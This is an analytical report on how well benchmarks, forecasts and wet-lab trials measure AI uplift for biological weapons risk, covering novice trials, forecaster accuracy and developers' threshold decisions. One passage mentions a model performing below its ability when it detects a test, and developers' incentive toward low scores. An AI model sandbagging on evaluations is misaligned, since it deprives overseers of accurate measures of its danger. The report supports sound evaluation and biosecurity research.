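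Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents predicted what share of novices would complete three core laboratory tasks, with and without language models, in a trial run by the research group Active Site.

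| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Observed result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated how well novices would do and expected AI to help. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the observed success rates, and the biosecurity experts' accuracy fell between that of the virologists and the superforecasters. The virologists knew the most about the work, but perhaps people who find a procedure routine forget how hard it was to learn.

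The virologists appear to have predicted AI's effect more accurately than the superforecasters did. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double the rate. The observed ratio was about 0.8. The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed, but the virologists may have been poor at judging beginners without being especially prone to overestimate how much AI would help.

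The trial result was noisy. With 153 participants, the observed rates correspond to about five successes in the internet-only group and four in the AI group. If the true rate for the internet-only group had been 12%, a result that low would occur about 9% of the time, so the median forecast for that group may not have been far off. The forecast for the AI group is much harder to defend, because the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million if the true rate had been 27%.

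Comparisons between groups of forecasters are weaker. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three groups, although their order stayed the same in more than 75% of simulated resamplings. They caution against drawing firm conclusions from "a single, somewhat noisy result". All 77 people predicted the outcome of the same trial, so an unusual feature of that trial could have made most of them wrong.

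### From laboratory success to outbreak risk

The institute also asked the forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak was in 2028. It counted outbreaks that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage, whether they came from attacks or laboratory accidents. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

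Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was a small revision for people who had been so wrong about the trial, but it could be reasonable if they already thought novices with chatbots accounted for little of the risk.

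Their answers to hypothetical questions point the same way. The forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models and different results:

| Novices who succeed with AI | Median forecast of outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the middle case, AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed as the internet alone does, but the forecast of outbreak risk only slightly more than doubles. The three medians lie close to a straight line:

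outbreak risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × (percentage of novices who succeed)

On this reading, the forecasters attributed about 0.2 percentage points of the risk to causes unrelated to novices' success in the trial, such as accidents or skilled attackers. They added about 0.02 percentage points of risk for each percentage point of novice success. The formula summarises what the forecasters believed, and nobody has observed the relationship it describes.

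This link is useful because forecasters judge how much a laboratory result should matter before anyone knows the result. The median forecaster would disagree both with a developer who dismissed a fivefold uplift as irrelevant and with a critic who claimed that it made an outbreak five times as likely. But the link is itself an expert judgement, and misjudging how many people would attempt an attack would distort it.

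### Whether scoring can improve expert judgement

Supporters of structured forecasting can reply that the experts' mistakes are a reason to use it more. If the virologists had advised a company in private, nobody would have known how far off they were. Once forecasters write down numbers, researchers can score them, give more weight to those who do well and tell the others where they went wrong. Such scores are a better basis for choosing advisers than job titles. Parry and colleagues scored answers to 12 questions with known outcomes and identified the top 15 forecasters, of whom ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts.

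But the scoring works only for questions whose answers are known. The top 15 initially gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far below the 0.3% for the whole sample, and they too disagreed widely. Nobody can soon find out who was right, because estimates of 0.005% and 1% would both be consistent with no outbreak in 2028. At those annual rates, it would take about 300 years without an outbreak before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1.

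The range of outbreak forecasts narrowed considerably in the second survey, when respondents could see one another's answers as well as the trial results. This greater agreement does not necessarily mean the forecasts became more accurate, because some respondents may have learned from better arguments while others may just have moved towards the group.

For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the middle half of forecasters predicted that between 6% and 7.5% of novices with AI would succeed. In a trial of the same size, one additional success would change the rate by 1.3 percentage points, almost the width of that range. Forecasters expected the rate to reach 11% by 2030. Their close agreement about 2026, when the models would be newer, suggests that many of them started from the 2025 figure and added a little.

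Repeating the trial would test those predictions, and several repeats would show whether some forecasters are reliably better than others. For now, there is no simple way to correct expert opinion. The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, but Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

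## Whether test scores predict success in the laboratory

Rising benchmark scores are worrying only if they predict what people can do with a model's help. Researchers can check this in wet-lab trials, a substitute for observed attacks, by counting how many people succeed at harmless laboratory tasks. They can see whether the cells grew, so the result does not depend on an expert's opinion of a plan.

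### Novices with AI on written tasks

Researchers from the AI company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities first measured how much AI models help people with written biology questions and computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, reports the results. Ten people from non-scientific fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, using AI on some tasks and only the internet on others. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer tasks, usually one each. Those with AI could choose among several leading models of mid-2025 and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

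AI users' odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times those of the others, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Their accuracy was just over 17%, roughly three and a half times the others' 5% or so. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, and the latter score was higher than the expert virologists' average.

The models' own scores account for much of this gain. In a written test, a novice who copies a model's answer gets the same score as the model. Many participants would have done better by copying more. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI averaged 25.3%, while a model working alone scored 49.2%. The study is good evidence that novices can get useful answers from a model, but it did not test whether they could put those answers into practice in a laboratory.

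AI made no clear difference on a virology design problem, where participants averaged 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, so perhaps part of the uplift on other tasks came from AI helping participants find the right source. This is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. The written-test results also come from only ten people. Some participants had experience of testing models or writing prompts, so a typical novice might gain less.

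### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The Active Site trial is the largest test of whether gains in test scores carry over to physical work. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 156 hours each over eight weeks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

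The team randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. Participants received goals but no instructions, chose their own materials from a long list, and could try each task as often as they liked. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

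There were five tasks. Before the trial began, the team had decided that its main measure would be the share of people who completed three core tasks, which together model part of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
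|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI users did better on every task except assembling DNA, but slightly fewer of them completed all three core tasks. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, AI users had the higher completion rate on 21. Anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the 21 comparisons overlap heavily and are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

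The clearest gain was in growing cells, where AI users succeeded about six days sooner. Their higher success rate was not quite statistically significant in the full group (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025), but would not be after a standard correction for testing four tasks, which requires a value below 0.0125.

The trial also shows how much error comes from multiplying success rates as if the steps were independent. Multiplying the internet-only group's rates on the core tasks (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12) predicts that about 1.2% would complete all three, but 6.6% did. Part of the difference arose because nobody was allowed to start producing virus before succeeding with cells, but people who managed one hard task also seem to have been more likely to manage another. The same multiplication predicts 2% for the AI group, so a tester who relied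 on it would have concluded that AI raised the chance of finishing by about two-thirds.

### How much uplift the trial can exclude

Four participants succeeded with AI and five without it. The ratio of the two groups' success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. If two more AI users had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate.

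Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% (p₀) to about 12.3% (p₁). For an 80% chance of detecting that change with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

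n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The two constants correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. The answer is about 320 people per group, four times as many as took part.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The team had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

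The best guess is that AI gives a modest benefit. In the pooled analysis, the probability that AI helps at all on a typical task is about 85%, and a fourfold benefit is very unlikely. But a developer could not cite the trial as proof that the models gave no uplift, because a twofold benefit is well within the interval.

The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Its members sell the kind of models the team tested, which is a conflict of interest. Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the design. The team had also publicly registered its main measure in advance, which would have made it hard to change that measure to suit the results.

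### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

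Three of the five AI users finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the other five. After a second attempt, four AI users and three of the others had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three AI users and two of the others. Even the first-attempt gap is weak evidence that AI helped, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of AI about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the results are a poor guide to what either group could have done alone.

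Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, and recommend choosing one that almost nobody can complete without AI. The risk, as Hong's trial shows, is that AI may not be enough either, leaving both groups with completion rates near zero. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing the work into segments that every participant attempts, even after failing an earlier one. This would help because in Hong's trial, someone who could not keep cells alive never got to try producing the virus.

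They also argue that researchers should concentrate on observing how people use AI and abandon formal significance tests. Observation did reveal problems that a success rate would hide. In preparatory sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. But watching someone succeed with AI doesn't show whether they would have succeeded without it. To determine that, researchers need a sufficiently large comparison group.

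Developers have since replaced the models used in both trials. No research group appears to have published a completed wet-lab trial of 2026 models, although Active Site says it is committed to repeating its earlier trial.

### Why AI helped less in the laboratory

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the Scale AI study with Hong's trial and infers that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Both teams used similar models, so newer AI cannot explain the difference in results. But the studies had different participants, tasks and scoring, and neither study randomly assigned people to written or physical work.

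Low statistical power explains only part of the gap. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, as it did for correct answers in the written study, about 17 of the 77 AI users should have finished, but only four did. The trial was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none, but its result makes a benefit of that size implausible.

Another possible explanation is lack of manual skill, which fits best with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of weapons programmes. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that people needed to see the work done. But the results for individual tasks are evidence against this explanation. AI appeared to help most with growing cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, and more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed it too. AI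 users did worst, relative to the other group, at assembling DNA, which depends heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials. If lack of manual skill had been the main barrier, one would expect AI to help more with assembling DNA than with growing cells.

The models' wrong answers better explain the DNA result. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials for that task. AI users requested materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An error that loses one mark on a written test can set laboratory work back by a week. Novices are also poor at noticing such errors. In the Scale AI study, when participants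 using AI were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans conclude from the SecureBio and RAND analysis of participants' transcripts that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. This is a reason to expect more uplift in a future trial, but it doesn't show how much, since a novice with the right materials might still have failed at the next step.

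Some participants may also have used the models badly. In Hong's trial, 40% of AI users never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of sick cells might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed in growing cells. This suggests that asking more questions would not have been enough, though people may also ask more when they are stuck.

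Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a third group to a trial, made up of novices who exchange text messages with an experienced biologist. If that group also failed, written advice would not be enough, however good models became. If it did well, its success rate would be a rough estimate of what novices could achieve with a model that matched the biologist.

### What the trials imply about written tests

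The trial results are a first check on Ho and Berg's view that the VCT is more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, the other two most common benchmarks in developers' reports.

WMDP is the least suitable benchmark for predicting laboratory success because it tests factual knowledge, and everyone in Hong's trial could look up facts online. Participants struggled to decide which facts applied to their work. WMDP has low construct validity as a measure of how well a model helps with that decision, even if it fairly measures what the model knows.

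Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their high scores on LAB-Bench's cloning questions, which are about assembling DNA. In the laboratory, about 12 AI users and 14 people in the internet-only group succeeded at this task. These numbers are too small to rule out a benefit, but the trial showed no visible uplift on the skill it most clearly shares with the test. The format of the questions may explain this. Laurent and colleagues found that models did much worse on similar tasks without answer choices, and a novice in a laboratory doesn't have answer choices either.

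The VCT's troubleshooting questions most resemble the problems people had. But a novice may not know the technical terms, which details matter or what to photograph. Novices in the Scale AI study did not face this difficulty, because each VCT question already contained an expert's description of the problem. The test may therefore have good construct validity for measuring how much AI helps trained biologists, but less for measuring how much it helps novices.

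Ho and Berg also thought sceptics overstated the importance of hands-on skill. They pointed out that virologists do not seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles. The novices' success in growing cells gives this view some support. But few people in either group produced the virus, and the published success rates do not show how many of those failures resulted from poor technique.

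### What a laboratory trial leaves out

Hong and colleagues did not ask participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as an attacker might have to. They kept the tasks separate, so participants did not carry their own products from one to the next, and they made the DNA work simpler than it often is in practice. The participants were paid volunteers who did not have to decide to hurt anyone or work in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers secrecy a serious handicap for real programmes.

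These omissions affect the difference in success rates more predictably than the ratio. If only one person in ten could obtain a working laboratory, and AI didn't change that, both success rates and the difference between them would be a tenth as large, but the ratio would stay the same. If AI also helped people get a laboratory, the trial's ratio would be too low.

Other features of the trial could inflate its estimate of uplift. The models had no safety filters, whereas a member of the public would have to get round them or use a model without them. The team also blocked email and messaging and stopped participants from posting questions on forums, to prevent outside help. Outside the trial, people without AI could ask someone knowledgeable, so a model might help them less.

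The trial may also understate uplift. Ho and Berg note that a real attacker could spend much longer on the work and would probably be more determined. But extra time could narrow the gap between the groups as well as widen it. The AI users grew their cells sooner, and the internet-only group might have caught up with a few more months.

The largest omission from laboratory trials may be expert users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but all their participants were close to beginners. If SecureBio is right that the first offenders will be people who were already almost capable of an attack, a trial with novices tests the wrong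 group. Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and vary widely in skill.

### Correlates of uplift

In vaccine research, a correlate of protection is something easy to measure, such as the level of an antibody in the blood, that predicts whether a vaccinated person will fall ill. Researchers find one by comparing the antibody levels of people in a large trial who caught the disease with the levels of those who did not. They can then assess an updated vaccine from blood samples, without waiting to see who gets sick.

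SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that would predict how much a model helps people in a laboratory. Researchers would go through the records of a trial to find where a model's advice helped or misled participants. They would then match each of these points to existing benchmark questions or write new ones. If a newer model answered those questions correctly, they would have some reason to expect more uplift from it.

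Romero-Severson and colleagues independently make a similar recommendation, to build benchmarks from the difficulties seen in large trials. This would make test designers less dependent on proxy knowledge for the laboratory part of an attack. B3 relies on experts' guesses about where AI might help, but trial records could show designers where novices got stuck.

The simplest calibration would be a straight line:

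uplift = a + b × benchmark score

To estimate how laboratory success changes with a model's test score, researchers need trials of models with different scores. So far they have one large trial, Hong's, and a single data point fits a line of any slope. A second trial would determine the line, but testing whether the relationship is linear would take at least three. Participants in Hong's trial could also switch between models, so its result can't be matched to any one model's score.

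### The cost and timing of regular trials

In a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, an organiser of the Active Site trial proposes running such trials about twice a year. Developers would keep using benchmarks to test each new model, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks could be trusted. Ho and Berg suggested the same interval the year before.

Timing is the main reason for this arrangement. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Active Site's trial took eight weeks, after a team of four had spent more than a year on the project. Developers released four new leading models during the trial.

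METR's post puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The LAB-Bench figure is far above SecureBio's estimate for a benchmark. But spread over the 27 models that Justen tested, the VCT cost only about $15,000 per model, plus the cost of running it. According to the post, however, models now beat most benchmarks within months, so much of the benchmarks' value is short-lived.

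Two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million, which companies that spend billions on computing can afford. The post argues that skilled staff are scarcer than money. It also describes most of the costs as fixed, so that adding another model to a trial is easy. That seems optimistic if the aim is calibration, because researchers would have to divide participants among the models to get a separate result for each, and groups of 77 were already too small. SecureBio expects that researchers might manage one trial a year.

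The proposal works only when a developer can reverse a release. If a trial finds dangerous uplift from a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten its safeguards. Once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can take it back, so a trial that finishes six months later comes too late.

### When a calibration applies to new models

A calibration based on older models holds for a new one only if the benchmark still measures what limits people's success. For example, a novice might need both correct advice and good technique, and have a 20% chance of getting the technique right. A model that raises the chance of correct advice from 30% to 90% would then raise the overall success rate from 6% to 18%. A model whose advice was always correct would raise it only to 20%, however much higher it scored on the benchmark. Vaccine researchers face the same problem when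 a new vaccine protects people through a different part of the immune system, because antibody levels may no longer predict who falls ill.

For a benchmark score to predict uplift, people also have to keep using AI in roughly the same way. Participants in Hong's trial typed questions and read the replies. If novices become more skilled at using models, or start using agents that control laboratory robots, the same benchmark score could correspond to much more uplift. Third parties may also take months to build tools that make a model more useful, so a trial conducted soon after the model's release could miss the effect of those tools.

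Benchmark scores can also misstate a model's ability. SecureBio warns that test answers can leak into a model's training data, which raises its score without improving its ability. Scores can also be too low if testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, or if the model performs below its ability when it detects a test. Developers have a reason to prefer low scores when high ones would bring restrictions.

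Researchers would also have to show that a benchmark predicts uplift better than general AI progress does. Many benchmark scores rise together as models improve, according to METR's post. If uplift rises too, it will correlate with a mathematics test as well as with the VCT. Researchers could check this better by comparing models that have similar general ability but different scores on the biology benchmark, to see whether the higher-scoring models help people more in the laboratory.

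Finally, a trend fitted to past models may not hold at higher scores. SecureBio gives the example of AI coding agents, whose test scores rose steadily but which became popular very quickly once they were good enough for many real programming jobs. Laboratory help could have a similar threshold, and nobody knows where it would be. When a new model scores well above every model in earlier trials, its developer would need a new trial to know how much the model helps.

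## What a low score and a high score each justify

Anthropic (2026) released Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within a few weeks in September and October, too quickly for any laboratory trial to keep up. Developers therefore rely largely on test scores when deciding how to release a model, and they can usually conclude more from a low score than from a high one.

Suppose an attacker needs a certain piece of knowledge and can get it only from an AI model. A model that does badly on questions about that knowledge probably can't supply it, so a low score is evidence against danger. A high score shows only that one obstacle may be gone, since the attacker might still lack equipment or laboratory technique, or might not know what to ask.

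Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, calls this pattern "one-directionality". Companies respond to high scores by commissioning harder tests, first of facts, then of troubleshooting, then of laboratory work. Each time, a sceptic can name an obstacle that the new test leaves out. The blog warned that models might match experts on every available test as soon as 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. Models have since overtaken experts on several of the best-known tests, and people still disagree about what that proves.

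### When a low score rules danger out

A low score rules out a danger only if attackers need the model to have the tested knowledge. A trained virologist might want help with a single unfamiliar technique, and a model that fails most virology questions could still explain that technique well. A low score on the VCT is therefore more reassuring about novices, who would depend on the model for troubleshooting, than about specialists. Whoever writes the threat model must judge what an attacker could do without, so ruling out a danger also depends on proxy knowledge.

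The testers must also have drawn out the model's full ability. SecureBio treats most scores as lower bounds, because a determined user may have better tools, write better prompts or train the model further. Meta tried several sets of standing instructions in *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, its assessment of an openly released programming model, and reported the highest score. But it did not retrain the model for harmful purposes, because it assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models.

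That assumption is weak for a model anyone can download, since one skilled person could retrain it and share the result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a similar problem with a model trained on genetic data. Its developers left some dangerous material out of the training data, but other researchers recovered a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further.

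Meta's model did no better on biological and chemical tests than three open models that people could already download, so Meta judged that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk. This is a sensible argument about one release, but it doesn't show that the model is harmless, because the other three could already be dangerous.

### How much a score should change the estimate

The asymmetry between low and high scores is easier to see with numbers, all of them invented here. Before testing a new model, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. Dangerous models score high 95% of the time, and harmless models do so 20% of the time. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a model with a high score is dangerous:

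P(dangerous | high) = (0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.35

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and 95 of those would score high. Of the 900 harmless models, 180 would also score high. In total, 275 models would score high, of which 95 are dangerous, and 725 would score low, of which only five (0.7%) are dangerous.

Saturation makes a high score weaker evidence of danger. If models have improved so much that 80% of harmless ones also score high, the high scorers include 720 harmless models and 95 dangerous ones, and a high score raises the probability of danger only from 10% to about 12%. Poor testing most weakens the evidence from low scores. If testers elicit so little of dangerous models' ability that only 60% of them score high, a model with a low score still has a 5% chance of being dangerous.

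| | Danger after a high score | Danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Test separates models well | 35% | 0.7% |
| Saturated test | 12% | 2.7% |
| Testers miss some ability | 25% | 5.3% |

The starting estimate of how likely a model is to be dangerous matters as much as the test. Suppose a good test gives high scores to 95% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. After a high score, someone who began at 1% would reach only about 5%, while someone who began at 50% would reach 83%, so two people who agree about the test could still disagree about the model. Nobody can look up the real values of the 95% and the 20%, because there is no record of which past models were dangerous.

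More tests help if their results are independent. Two high scores on independent tests of the same quality would raise the probability from 10% to about 71%. Results on real tests are correlated, though, because a generally capable model tends to do well on all of them. By Ho and Berg's count, Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's set is more informative, but it provides far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

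SecureBio argues that saturation is manageable. If testers give an old test and its harder replacement to some of the same models, they can track progress without a break. This would show how fast models are improving, but testers would still have to judge what score on the new test is dangerous.

### Why Anthropic could not rule out the risk from Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 followed this logic closely. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. The policy also required them for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold, so a lack of evidence of danger was not enough to avoid them.

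Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. According to the announcement, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, the company could no longer clearly rule out the risk as it had for every earlier model. It ruled out the risk for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time.

Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers planning trials, expert red teaming, virology questions and parts of LAB-Bench, among other tests. One reason Anthropic gave for the safeguards was that Opus 4 was clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 at some proxy tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that, in the planning trial, people using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, and people using Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Both ratios were well below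 the fivefold increase that Anthropic had defined as a significant additional risk.

The planning trial therefore did not show that Opus 4 was dangerous. Anthropic made its decision because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift, which it later attributed to better results on its evaluations. The different conclusion about Sonnet 4 would be weakly supported if it rested on the planning trial alone, because each group had only eight to ten people.

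Anthropic also wanted to run and improve the safeguards before it needed them, and it said it might remove them if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The decision is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the company thought the model was. Ho and Berg thought the precaution largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. These judgements are compatible because a risk can be unproven but still too uncertain to dismiss.

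### How Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5.5

By September 2026, Anthropic was using separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. It treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for significantly helping someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, but found that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel ones.

The CB-1 classification continued an existing practice, since Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July. *Section 2*, an online summary of Claude Mythos Preview's evaluations, reports that earlier in the year the company thought that model had probably crossed the threshold, and that it could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts substantial time. This is a stronger finding than being unable to rule out a risk. But saving an expert time is different from enabling a beginner,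 and no published study has observed a beginner making such a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic says it "treats" a model as having the ability, which suits a working assumption better than a demonstrated fact.

Ruling out CB-2 takes more judgement, because the threshold concerns rare expertise that a fixed set of questions can't easily measure. Anthropic ran only automated biological tests on Haiku 5.5 because it was not one of the most advanced models, which implies that models like Opus 5.5 also undergo tests with human experts and participants. Those results depend on the graders' judgement, as they did for Mythos Preview.

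Anthropic then concluded that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were below CB-2 because Opus 5.5 and other stronger models were. The inference is sound only if the smaller models are weaker in every ability that matters. In one part of a test, Haiku 5.5 predicted properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did, although it struggled to use its predictions in new designs. Any mistake about Opus 5.5 would also affect Anthropic's verdicts on the smaller models.

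The result also depends on how the threshold is worded. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 was previously described in terms of helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the revised description, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the old description and not the new one. In June, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but was still below CB-2.

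Anthropic adds restrictions before a model crosses CB-2. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards than Sonnet 5.5, and they limit some biology research that could do good as well as harm. *Section 2* reports that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can consider more evidence, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when a developer has broken its own rules.

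### Fixing the criteria in advance

Amazon researchers and specialists from Nemesys Insights proposed a stricter approach in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* in July 2026. They set numerical criteria before collecting data, so that nobody could adjust the standard to suit the results. They tested a model using plans from 527 participants or teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some planned with the internet alone, some used the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day.

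To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the scale, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. A full finding of uplift also required enough expert-level instruction, enough practical instruction, and a high enough estimated chance that the plans would succeed. Only the radiological tests met all the criteria. Amazon changed the model and reported that the revised model passed a retest.

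Requiring all four results makes a positive finding more convincing than a negative one. Suppose a dangerous model has an 80% chance of meeting each criterion, a harmless one has a 20% chance, and the results are independent. The dangerous model would meet all four only 41% of the time, and the harmless one almost never would. If the initial chance of danger were 10%, a positive finding would raise it to about 97%, but a negative finding would lower it only to 6%. This would reverse the usual pattern, in which a low score is more informative than a high one. In practice the criteria overlap, so the effect would be smaller.

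The two criteria about instruction also did little to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, because the model met them in all four fields. The researchers call expert-level instruction a baseline ability.

The researchers based their threshold for a plan's chance of success on the Maryland database. Of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 23 led to its use, so they required a likelihood of at least 26%. Specialists gave the AI-assisted biological plans a 7% chance. But the 26% comes from plots that became public, many of them probably much less ambitious than an attack meant to harm at least 100 people. The threshold also doesn't measure uplift, since a model could raise a novice's chance from 0.1% to 7%, a seventyfold increase, and still fall below it.

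The researchers set the threshold for mass casualties at 4% because four of the 89 plots had caused ten or more casualties. None had caused 100. Technical specialists put the average chance of mass casualties from the AI-assisted plans at 2.6%, while specialists in terrorist operations put it at 19.6%. The researchers used the lower figure, so the plans fell below the threshold. The plans would have easily met it if the researchers had used the higher figure or the average of the two. Announcing the rule beforehand kept the researchers from manipulating it later, but doesn't show that it was a good rule.

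Planned Obsolescence also calls for agreement in advance on what would justify drastic action. Its imagined gold standard is a large trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, perhaps with $50,000 each, three months and a basic laboratory. The post raises the question of whether a 5% success rate would be alarming, or only a 50% rate. In Hong's trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, so a success rate alone would be a poor trigger, and any agreed threshold should include the baseline.

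### Whether to act before the evidence improves

Peppin and colleagues think policymakers should focus on developing better threat models and tests before relying on the existing ones or making them compulsory. They want researchers to study the whole chain of an attack, use proper comparison groups and pay more attention to models built specifically for biology. They also say dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

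Their best argument is that a high score is too ambiguous to justify burdensome rules. Attackers usually need information early, and a model that supplies it may barely change their chance of success. A law requiring developers to run weak tests could tie up scarce specialists and give a false sense of safety when models passed. The controlled studies they reviewed found no statistically significant uplift from language models, but those studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, and models have since become much more capable.

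SecureBio argues that benchmarks are the best evidence available at a price and speed that developers can sustain. It ranks evidence in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, model evaluations, laboratory trials and real incidents. Critics rarely consider the risk of waiting for a higher tier. By the time of an incident people might have died, and it might still be unclear what part AI played. SecureBio therefore thinks governments must accept more uncertainty here than in drug approval, where wrongly dismissing a danger would do less harm.

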